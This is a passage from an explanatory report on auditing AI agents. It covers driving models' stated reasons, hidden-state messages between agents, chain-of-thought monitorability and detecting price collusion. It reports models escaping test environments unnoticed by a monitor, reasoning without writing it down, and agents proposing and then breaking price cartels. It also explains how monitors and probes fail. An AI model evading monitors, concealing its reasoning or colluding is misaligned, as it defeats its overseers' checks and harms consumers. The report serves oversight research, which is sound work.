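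|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its content. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to content, but even its largest response was only about a fifth as large as its response to losing its cameras.

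A small response to false text can be safe. If the edited text describes a clear road but the images show a pedestrian, the model should follow the images. But the less the text influences the path, the less useful it is as an explanation of the path.

The researchers also checked whether the unedited reasons matched the paths. When AutoVLA's text gave a direction of left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. The figures were 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, both close to chance. The test may overstate the mismatch, because a small move left on a road that bends right still ends on the right. Measuring the path relative to the lane would show whether it does.

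AutoVLA's results show why agreement between a model's stated reason and its action doesn't establish that the reason caused the action. AutoVLA's text usually predicted its path, but changing the text's content moved the path only a little. Most likely, the images determined both. An auditor who checked only whether the text and path matched would have rated AutoVLA highly.

In a separate test, the researchers erased the object that the model had named, including its shadow and reflections, and reran the model. The new text no longer mentioned the object in any of the cases they examined, but the path did not always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision changed from a nudge right to a nudge left while the path stayed about the same. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) also cites earlier work in which small changes to the image altered Alpamayo-R1's actions, sometimes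 enough to cause a collision, while its stated reasons stayed the same.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on 7,285 questions about what causes a car's behaviour, such as whether it would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for guessing. The correlation between a model's accuracy on these questions and the error in its driving path was −0.1, which the researchers took as evidence that language and driving are separate. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.6 and 0.5.

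They also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasons with contradictory ones and found no change in its path. This result seems to conflict with the 0.64 metres that Manalu and colleagues measured, but it came from a single scene, so their larger experiment deserves more weight.

Developers can train models to give more consistent reasons. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) first had a person compare 200 pairs of answers from Alpamayo models before and after a stage of training meant to improve their driving. The driving paths often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then built a second model that scores whether the reasons fit the scene, one another and the action, and used its scores as a training reward. Consistency was 4 per cent higher than with an existing method for aligning reasons with actions,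 and 18 per cent higher than with training on path error alone.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass every consistency check and still choose its path by some other process. Their stronger evidence comes from edited scenes containing rare situations, where the trained model responded to the change 1.6 times as much as an existing model did. All of these experiments used models that drive by camera. To learn whether a lidar-based model's stated reasons would do better or worse, researchers would have to erase the named object from its point cloud and rerun the model.

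## Reading messages made of a model's internal activations

When a driving model states a reason, an auditor can at least test that statement. But some language models exchange latent messages, which consist only of the numbers a model computes in the process of choosing its words. An auditor can try to translate such a message, which suggests what it contains. Swapping the message for another and watching the receiving model shows whether the contents affected what that model did.

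### How one model passes hidden states to another

Interlat, the system that Du and colleagues built, has a sender that makes a plan and a receiver that carries it out. It works in four steps:

1. The sender writes a plan in words. Interlat saves the last layer's hidden state just before the sender chooses each token.
2. A small trained network, the adapter, converts these hidden states into a form that the receiver can use.
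3. A model normally turns each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Interlat places the converted hidden states among the embeddings of the receiver's instructions, between two markers. The input becomes [*e*(*x*₁), …, *e*(*x*ᵢ), *h*₁, …, *h*_L, *e*(*x*ⱼ)], where each *e*(*x*) is an embedding and each *h* a hidden state.
4. The receiver processes the whole sequence as if it were text and chooses an action.

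Without the adapter, the receiver still wrote fluent replies but completed only 4 per cent of familiar household tasks, compared with 70 per cent with the adapter. Training rewards the receiver for choosing the right action, for reacting differently to a message from the wrong task, and for staying close to what it would do if it read the written plan. For about the first 2,000 training steps, the receiver did not distinguish right messages from wrong ones, and then it abruptly learned to do so.

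When Du and colleagues sent the written plan instead of the hidden states, success on familiar tasks fell from 70.5 to 64.3 per cent. The gap was narrower on a mathematics benchmark, where sending hidden states scored 36.9 per cent and sending the written plan scored 34.4 per cent. A single model trained on full written plans did better than both, at 38.4 per cent.

A compressed version skips the written plan, which removes the text that an auditor could have read. The sender produces as few as eight hidden states instead of more than 400, which cuts the time to generate a message from 9.2 seconds to 0.2. With these shorter messages, the receiver completed 66.4 per cent of familiar tasks but only 60.5 per cent of unfamiliar ones, slightly fewer than with no message.

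*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a method that needs no training. Each agent feeds its last hidden state back into itself as the next input, for up to 80 steps, without choosing a token. It then passes the next agent its key-value cache, the numbers that every layer stores for each position it has processed. That agent puts the cache in front of its own, and only the last agent writes text.

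LatentMAS produced 70.8 to 83.7 per cent fewer output tokens than agents that exchange text, and ran 4 to 4.3 times as fast. Zou and colleagues also report accuracy gains of up to 14.6 per cent, but these were less consistent. On easy school science questions, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller models tested, rose from 96.4 to 98.6 per cent while its output fell from 2,420 tokens to 581. A larger model reduced its output by about as much but became slightly less accurate.

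The cache covers the sender's entire input as well as its latent steps, so passing it on also passes on the sender's instructions and any private data in them. The cache is also large, at about 147 kilobytes per token for Qwen3-8B, one of the models tested, or 147 megabytes for a 1,000-token input. The operator does not have to store all of it, because the sender's part of LatentMAS is deterministic, as Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) note in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*. An operator who saves the input text, the software version and the settings can recompute the cache later, apart from small rounding differences between computers.

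### Cars that share learned features

An older example of machine messages without words comes from experimental systems, built since about 2019, in which cars share the features their detection software computes instead of raw lidar points or finished object lists. The sending car broadcasts a top-down map of its features. The receiving car rotates and shifts this map to match its own position, merges it with its own map, and then looks for objects. If two cars each receive ten lidar points from the same pedestrian, neither may have enough to detect the pedestrian alone. The pedestrian would then be missing from both cars' object lists, but the merged features might be enough for a detection.

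A map of 100 by 100 cells, with 64 two-byte numbers in each, takes 1.28 megabytes, compared with 13 bytes per object in a standard message. Designers therefore compress the maps with another trained network, which makes them even harder to interpret. The plausibility checks for V2V messages don't work on these maps because no single number represents a speed or a position.

However, each cell corresponds to a patch of road, so the auditor can blank the cells around a pedestrian, rerun the receiving car's software and see whether the pedestrian disappears from its object list. Running the sender's detector on the map gives a partial translation, but it leaves out the faint evidence that was the reason for sharing features.

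### Translating a message into words

The quickest way to translate a hidden state is to use the model's own output step. To choose a token, a model takes the dot product of its final hidden state and a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. An auditor can do the same with an intercepted message. Suppose a hidden state is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three tokens: "left" (1, 0), "right" (0, 1) and "stop" (1, 1). The scores are 2, 1 and 3, which give probabilities of 24, 9 and 67 per cent. The best translation is "stop", but "left" is also plausible.

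This method suits Interlat, which sends last-layer states, but is poorly suited to a cache, because the model does not convert the cached numbers directly into words. Even for Interlat, reporting only the most likely token can mislead. Du and colleagues found that their trained compressed messages spread probability more evenly over the ten most likely tokens than untrained ones did. They interpret this as a sign that the message preserves several possible plans. A hidden state can also hold far more information than a token, so a one-word translation may omit much of it.

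Developers can also train a language model as a decoder that answers questions about activations. They record activations while a model reads text whose content they know, insert them into the decoder's input much as Interlat does, and reward correct answers. An auditor can then ask, "What spending limit is in this message?" and receive a sentence in reply.

The decoded sentence may be fluent but wrong. Suppose 95 per cent of the training messages about flights gave a limit of €200. A decoder that ignored the activations and always answered "€200" would be right 95 per cent of the time, but it would fail on a message that authorised €900. A decoder could also report the limit correctly but leave out an instruction that nobody asked about. To catch guessing, the auditor can ask the same questions with the activations removed or replaced by those from another message. If the answers stay the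 same, they come from patterns the decoder learned in training. The test questions should have answers the decoder couldn't guess, such as random strings of letters.

An auditor can also use sparse features to translate a message piece by piece. Software learns a dictionary of thousands of directions and approximates each hidden state using only a few of them: *h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a direction and each *a* its strength. The auditor labels a direction by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. A message about a flight might break down into "airline", "price limit" and "urgent".

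These labels are guesses, and the rebuilt state never matches the original exactly. If the dictionary accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in a message, the remaining 10 per cent has no label but still reaches the receiver. The auditor can test whether the unlabelled part matters by sending the receiver the rebuilt message and comparing how it acts with how it acts on the original. A dictionary trained on ordinary text may also work badly on messages that an adapter has converted.

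### Swapping a message to test its effect

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) distinguishes the information a message encodes from the information the receiver uses. As with probes, the receiver may ignore a fact that the auditor decodes, so the auditor also needs a matched control.

The choice of replacement affects the result. Accuracy on medical exam questions fell by 14.7 points when Cheng and colleagues replaced LatentMAS's cache with zeros, but by only 0.4 points when they used the cache from a different question. An auditor who had only blanked the message would have wrongly concluded that the receiver relied on its content, when almost any well-formed cache would have worked.

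Cheng and colleagues then built a task that the receiver could not solve alone. Only the sender saw four invented names, each paired with an invented word, and the receiver had to match a word to its name. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache of irrelevant pairs, it scored 23 to 25 per cent, about what guessing would give. When it received another question's cache, its answer fitted that question about 64 per cent of the time.

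Swapping caches changed the Qwen3 models' accuracy by less than 2.8 points on school mathematics and science questions that the receiver could solve alone. A swap test that finds no effect is weak evidence that the channel is harmless, unless the sender had information the receiver needed. Systems also differ in how much information they transfer. On the invented-word task, KVComm transferred part of the sender's information, but Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer through another system, C2C.

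Averages can also hide a message's effects. Zhang and Emu found that LatentMAS's messages lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems by only 1 point, because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. Receiving a message from another problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and having the right content raised it by 5.17. For the larger Qwen3-8B, tested on 60 problems, receiving a message from another problem raised accuracy and having the right content lowered it. The samples are too small to establish the exact size of these effects, but the results show why an auditor should not treat an unchanged success rate as proof that a message did nothing.

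*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, October 2026) applied the swap test to diffusion language models, which start with a masked answer and revise it repeatedly instead of writing from left to right. Each agent sees only its own part of the evidence. The sender compresses its unfinished state into four lists of 128 numbers, about one kilobyte in total, and the receiver uses them while revising its own answer.

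| Task | No message | Right message | Message from another example | One late exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of invented facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% | not tested |
| Looking up a code, with the request and the table held by different agents | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 10.8% |
| Science questions with one supporting fact per agent | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% | 87.8% |

On the science questions, a wrong message hurt the receiver's answers more than no message did, so the receiver was using the content. In a more precise test on the code task, the researchers changed one entry in the sender's table, and the receiver gave the substituted code every time. They could predict this change in behaviour without translating any of the numbers in the message.

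The code task needs a request and then a reply, so a single exchange at the end failed. A log that stored only the last message would miss the request that determined the answer. On the science questions, one late exchange worked better than four earlier ones.

The experiment is limited evidence about ordinary agents. Gazzaev and colleagues trained a separate channel for each task, using the correct answers, and their first attempts to reuse a channel on other tasks brought no detectable benefit. For the chain of invented facts, training also explicitly rewarded messages that distinguished right facts from wrong ones, and Interlat's training has a similar reward. Swap tests on these systems therefore partly measure what training rewarded, and a channel not trained this way might carry much less information.

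### What LatentLens found inside the channel

A system of several agents differs from a single model both in passing messages and in giving agents separate roles and instructions. The roles and instructions may help even if the messages do not. *LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) separated these effects by testing LatentMAS on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine and programming. The main comparison kept the earlier agents' instructions but removed the latent steps. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

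| What the final agent received | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 77.06 | 79.14 |
| Earlier agents' instructions, without latent steps | 79.16 | 81.64 |
| Instructions and latent steps | 72.92 | 64.20 |
| Instructions and zeros in place of the latent steps | 78.93 | 82.59 |
| Instructions and text messages | 80.56 | 82.99 |

The instructions helped, but adding the latent steps lowered average accuracy by 6.24 and 17.45 points. About four-fifths of the larger model's loss came from the two programming benchmarks, where LatentMAS often produced invalid code.

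Much of that loss came from one component, a matrix that converts each hidden state into something like an input embedding. It does this badly for Qwen3-8B. Removing it brought accuracy back to 81.47 per cent, which was no better than with the instructions alone. The smaller model does not have this problem, but its accuracy still fell from 79.45 per cent with one latent step per agent to 64.29 per cent with 80 steps.

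These results can be reconciled with the perfect scores that Cheng and colleagues measured on invented words. The cache in that experiment included the sender's processed input, which contained the invented words. Yang and colleagues kept the earlier agents' processed instructions and removed only the latent steps. The processed instructions therefore probably carry most of the useful content in LatentMAS. This helps auditors, because the original instructions are text they can read.

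Yang and colleagues also used probes on the first agent's hidden states to identify the subject of a science question. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B, on a scale of 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Hidden states used | Field, when the agent writes text | Field, with latent steps | Narrower subfield, when the agent writes text | Narrower subfield, with latent steps |
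|---|---|---|---|---|
| First one | 89 | 89 | 44 | 47 |
| First 20 | 95 | 62 | 62 | 23 |

A probe with no information scored 22 for the field and 6 for the subfield. The probes became less accurate at identifying even the general subject as the latent steps accumulated. An auditor who validates a monitor on ordinary text processing should therefore expect it to do worse on latent messages and test it separately on those.

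The study covers one system, mostly with a single run per condition. The probes can detect only topic labels that a flat boundary can separate, so the information may still be present when a score is low.

### Forbid, keep a text record or monitor

An operator who runs several agents can forbid latent messages, allow them alongside a text record, or allow them while software monitors the activations.

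Forbidding models to send each other activations has a clear advantage, because the log of their text messages then contains exactly what the receiver got. Text also limits how much information a message can carry. A ban is easy to enforce with models that companies offer only through an API, since customers usually cannot obtain or insert hidden states.

Having agents exchange text instead of activations mainly takes more time and computing. Zou and colleagues report that agents exchanging text write 3.4 to 6.1 times as many tokens. Whether text also lowers accuracy is less certain. Interlat outperformed its text version on household tasks, but in LatentLens the text agents outperformed the latent ones with both models.

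A ban on latent messages between agents would not cover the reasoning inside each agent. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers have relied on reading it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in December 2026, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

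According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

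The institute also instructed models to break out of simulated test environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs it attempted, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused in 64 per cent of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of them. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

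The trend toward models reasoning without writing it down will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better before further training can also reason better without writing anything down. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that watching a model's actions alone worked far less well than reading its reasoning.

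Under a ban on latent messages, the text agents send each other is a complete record of what they told one another, because the receiver gets nothing else. The ban therefore remains useful even as agents do more of their thinking unseen, which makes their written reasoning weaker evidence of why they acted. Agents could still agree on code words, but an auditor can at least search the text for them.

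Agents can send latent messages alongside a text record and still keep some of the speed if the sender writes the record afterwards, while the receiver is already working. However, the record may not match the message. In full-length Interlat, the text and the hidden states come from the same run, but the text shows only the words chosen, while the states may also contain the alternatives. In the compressed version, the sender would have to write any text as a separate account.

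The operator can test whether the text record matches the latent message by running the receiver on the record alone and comparing its actions with those it took after the latent message. Frequent differences mean that the record omits something the receiver used. Interlat's training already penalises such differences, and removing that penalty lowered success on familiar tasks from 70 to 57 per cent, so keeping messages close to text need not reduce performance.

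Operators should also avoid training the sender to write records that look good. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives similar advice about written reasoning in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

Activation monitoring lets models communicate at full speed and does not depend on the sender's honesty. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, argues that a model that behaves differently when watched can defeat a test but may not defeat a tool that reads its computations. As written reasoning becomes less useful for oversight, overseers will need such tools whether or not they allow latent messages.

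Current tools for reading latent messages are a weak basis for allowing models to send them. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of large models working as agents. Du and colleagues acknowledge that latent messages could bypass safety measures that check language, and they did not test harmful instructions. Before relying on a monitor, an operator would need to plant forbidden content in real latent messages, measure how much of it the monitor catches, and repeat the test whenever anyone retrains the sender, adapter or receiver.

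*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI should not become more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinise. For agents that handle payments or control machinery, the evidence supports a ban on activation messages for now, because they save only seconds and tokens and their accuracy gains are doubtful. A text record is a reasonable compromise for work that people can check and reverse, such as drafting code that must pass tests before anyone uses it. Monitoring alone is best kept to research systems that cannot act outside their test environment.

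## Detecting coordination that nobody declared

Even when latent messages are banned, agents can coordinate in ordinary text, over a link nobody has found, or by reacting to each other's actions without sending any message. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion among AI agents as undesired cooperation. Reid and colleagues use "collusion" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying intent. An auditor therefore starts from behaviour, but behaviour that looks coordinated can have innocent causes.

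### Four explanations for one price

Suppose two shops let AI agents set the price of the same bottled drink, which costs each shop €1. The shops have 100 customers a day between them, who buy from the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices match. Competition would normally push the price down to about €1.10, but both agents charge €2 every day for a month. At least four explanations fit:

- **Authorised cooperation.** One company owns both shops and told the agents to charge the same price.
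- **Shared training or data.** Both shops use the same pricing model, which recommends €2 for this drink in this area.
- **Tacit coordination.** Each agent has learned that the other responds to a price cut with a cut of its own, so neither cuts.
- **A hidden message.** One agent proposed €2 to the other over a link that the shops' owners don't know about.

The price record is identical in all four cases, so we cannot tell from it which explanation is right. A high price also doesn't require a message. At €2, each shop earns €50 a day. An agent that cuts its price to €1.90 sells to everyone and earns €90 that day. If the other agent then drops to €1.10 permanently and the first has to match it, each earns €5 a day. Compared with staying at €2, the agent that cut its price gains €40 on the first day and loses €45 every day afterwards.

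Whether the cut pays depends on how much the agent values future profit. If a euro tomorrow is worth *δ* euros today, keeping the high price is better when 50/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 90 + 5*δ*/(1 − *δ*), which requires *δ* to be at least about 0.47. The rival must also respond quickly to deter the cut. If it took ten days, the agent would gain €400 before the price war began.

### Experiments with pricing agents

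Early experiments with pricing programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run profit from each price by trial and error. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes a 2020 finding by Calvano and colleagues that these programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level. The programs punished a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually raised them again. But they needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them.

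Later work showed that the result also depended on details such as how much the programs experimented and whether the sellers used the same algorithm. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 pairings, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the pairings had reached competitive prices.

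In one of the exceptions, two copies of an algorithm called UCB kept prices near the maximum, although each learned only from its own profits. An auditor would have found no messages between them and no direct use of the rival's prices.

Language models can arrive at high prices without long training on the task. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents saw each other's past prices but had no other contact, and nobody told them that their rival was a computer. Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions tested. One set mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The other stressed profit, and it led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. The August 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

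To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This result is better evidence than the agents' own explanations because only the written plans had changed.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers instead. Its agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1, and the "patient" ones had instructions to maximise profit over a longer period.

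| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |

The drop from 22 to 7 per cent when one agent sees less of its rival's prices fits the shop example, where a high price lasts only if each agent can detect and punish a cut. Using models of different sizes had almost no effect, so an auditor shouldn't assume that different models will compete.

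The way a company connects a model to the market can affect prices as much as the model does. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents that saw the raw history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. When both agents instead received summaries of their own profits and chose a range of prices to draw from for the next 25 rounds, they moved towards competitive prices. An auditor who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

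Agents that can exchange messages sometimes propose a cartel openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 simulation by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 suggested common prices to rival agents. In a later Andon Labs test with three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026). Vending Times reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the same test, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. A message proposing a cartel therefore doesn't prove that the agents coordinated prices, and matching prices can also arise without any such message.

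### Evidence from real markets

Higher profits after a company adopts AI pricing are weak evidence of coordination. In *The Rise of AI Pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2024) found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted it, but they could explain this with a model of a single firm that has no competitors and uses AI to learn about its customers.

German petrol stations provide a better test, because some local markets have only two of them. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used sudden changes in each station's pricing behaviour to infer when it had adopted pricing software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. In an earlier working paper, Assad estimated that margins in two-station markets rose by 28 per cent where both stations adopted the software and did not change where only one did. If the software had only helped each station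 to price better on its own, margins should have risen somewhat even with one adopter. The result suggests an interaction between the stations but doesn't show how it worked.

Many American landlords have used pricing software from the same supplier, RealPage. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, used data from 2005 to 2019 to compare two explanations for the software's effect on rents. The software might help each landlord respond faster to the market, or it might recommend the rents that maximise the landlords' combined profit. The table shows what each explanation predicts for landlords who use the software, compared with those who don't.

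| | Faster response | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| In a downturn | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |
| In a boom | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |
| As more neighbours adopt the software | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Rents rise and occupancy falls |

Data from a boom cannot show whether landlords are coordinating or only responding faster to the market. During the 2008–2010 recession, users of the software charged lower rents and had fuller buildings, so it did help them respond faster. However, rents were higher and occupancy lower in neighbourhoods where more landlords used the same software, which faster responses alone cannot explain. Rising costs in those neighbourhoods could also explain the pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim built a model of what renters were willing to pay. Using it, they found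 that the data fit better if users of the same software were maximising their joint profit rather than their separate profits, but they found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different software.

They estimate that this added $25 a month to the average rent of affected apartments. Slides that Calder-Wang and Kim presented the same month give $53, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They also say they did not detect an act of coordination. A preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, adds that pooling data can change rents even if every landlord still competes. It tries to identify rents too high for shared information alone to explain.

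The Justice Department sued RealPage, and in November 2025 it proposed a settlement. RealPage's software would no longer use competitors' private data when it sets rents, and any private data used to train it would have to be at least 12 months old. RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, according to Newsday. Cutting off the data is similar to blocking a channel in an experiment. If rents fell more where many landlords used the software than where few did, that would be evidence that the shared data had kept rents high, though not that the landlords had colluded.

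### A procedure for detecting coordination

Overseers should **map who can reach whom**, including through messages, shared files and any prices or other actions that agents can observe. The map should also include suppliers, because two companies can influence each other through a third without direct contact. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that an American appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City hotels in July. The plaintiffs allege that the hotels gave current private data to one pricing platform, knew that their competitors did the same, and nearly always followed its recommendations. A map of only the direct links between the hotels would have missed this alleged connection through the platform.

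An outsider may struggle to draw this map. According to the Kansas City Fed, firms do not publicly report whether they use AI pricing, so its researchers infer it from job adverts. Even an operator's own map can miss links, as shown by the message board that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used.

The auditor needs a baseline for how the agents behave when they cannot coordinate. The best way to get one is to run copies of the agents separately, with the same models, instructions and market data. If two isolated copies both choose €2, coordination isn't needed to explain why the agents agree on €2 in the real market. A baseline from unrelated agents would make similarities caused by shared training look like coordination.

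**An auditor can look for dependence that common inputs do not explain.** Suppose each of the two shops raises its price on 20 days out of 100. If the timing were unrelated, they would raise prices on the same day about four times (20 × 20 / 100). They do so 17 times, but this no longer looks suspicious once the auditor separates the days on which the wholesale cost rose.

| Days | Increases by each shop | Same-day increases expected by chance | Same-day increases observed |
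|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rose (20 days) | 16 | 12.8 | 13 |
| Cost did not rise (80 days) | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |

The wholesale cost explains the 13 matches on days when it rose, but not the other four. If each shop had picked its four days independently, the chance of all four matching would be about one in 1.6 million. The auditor should next check other inputs that the shops share, such as a weather forecast or an update to their pricing software.

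A group of *n* agents contains 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 subgroups of two or more, which is over a million for 20 agents. With that many to search, some subgroup will look coordinated by chance, so the auditor should either name the suspected group in advance or require much stronger evidence from a search.

**Intervene.** The auditor then changes one possible cause in a replay or simulation and keeps everything else the same.

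| Possible cause of the €2 price | What to change | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training or data | Run each agent alone | Both still choose €2 |
| Tacit coordination | Show one agent a false price cut by the other | It cuts its own price in response |
| Hidden message | Block the message, or replace it with a harmless one, but leave prices visible | The price changes |

Authorised cooperation needs a different check, because the auditor can ask the owner for the instruction that authorised it. Competitive sellers also match price cuts, so an agent's reaction to a false price cut doesn't prove tacit coordination. The evidence would be stronger if the agent passed up a profitable cut because it predicted retaliation, then started cutting prices once its rival could no longer see them.

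### Looking for collusion inside the agents

Monitors that read only messages may find little evidence of coordination. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) examined one set of simulations in which agents began to collude without being instructed to. The agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The researchers therefore used probes on each agent's activations and combined the results across the group.

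They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen collusive case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Suppose two collusive cases score 9 and 4, and two innocent ones score 5 and 1. The collusive case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

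Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions, then tested them on a different task, in which agents secretly signalled about cards in blackjack. The best method for each model scored 0.99 or more on this task. The probes worked less well on collusion that nobody had instructed, and no single way of combining the agents' scores was best on every task.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a reason to distrust collusion probes' near-perfect scores. In earlier tests, every colluding agent had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused it. Rose and colleagues' published probe could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe whose training examples included refusers reached 1.00, but fell to 0.61 once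 the instruction was removed from what the agents read.

In a test on committee discussions, a simple rule that looked only at the votes reached 0.990 when the discussion was scored after the vote. Before the vote, when a warning would still be useful, the same rule detected nothing. An auditor should ask whether the supplier tested the monitor on agents that refused to collude, and whether the monitor made its judgement before the outcome was known.

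A probe can still partly detect the decision itself. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to join. A probe trained on those choices separated joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was removed. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it caught 45 per cent of attempts.

### A monitor for secret auction bids

In *Beyond the Transcript* (August 2026), Kaur, Chari and colleagues tested a monitor that can be trained without examples of collusion. They built it for latent messages in simulated auctions. An auctioneer announced an item and a base price, agents bid, and the highest bid won. Some agents formed a cartel to keep bids low, and one member could pass another a latent message before it bid. A correlation identifier linked each message to the bid that followed.

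The researchers ran matched versions of each auction:

- Agents bid independently.
- They exchanged ordinary, neutral latent messages.
- They colluded in text.
- They colluded through a latent message.
- A neutral message replaced the collusive latent one.
- The cartel kept its aim, but the message was blocked.

The monitor learns what neutral messages look like and gives each new one three scores.

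The **anomaly score** measures how unusual the message is. For each number in the message, the monitor calculates how many standard deviations that number is from the neutral average and squares the result. It then averages the squares. A message of two numbers that are 1 and 3 standard deviations away scores (1 + 9) / 2 = 5, while a typical neutral message scores about 1.

The **influence score** measures how the message changes the bid. It compares the probabilities of different bids with the message, *p*, and in a matched control, *q*, preferably the version with the message blocked:

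influence = max(0, average bid under *q* − average bid under *p*) + 5 × *D*(*p*‖*q*)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose an agent is equally likely to bid 100 or 120 credits without the message, but with the message it bids 100 nine times out of ten and 120 otherwise. The average bid falls by 8, from 110 to 102. *D* is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37, so the influence score is 8 + 5 × 0.37, or about 9.8.

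The **feature score** uses a dictionary of sparse features learned from neutral messages. It rises when the dictionary cannot rebuild a message accurately, or when the message contains features rare or absent in neutral ones. Kaur and colleagues intend it mainly to help people interpret an alert.

Each score has a threshold that 95 per cent of neutral messages stay below. The monitor applies the scores in order, so a message that looks normal cannot raise a full alert, no matter how much it changes the bid. The table shows AUROC for this combined monitor and for each score alone.

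| Models | Combined | Anomaly | Influence | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.994 | 0.782 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.988 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.788 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.990 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.994 | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.803 |
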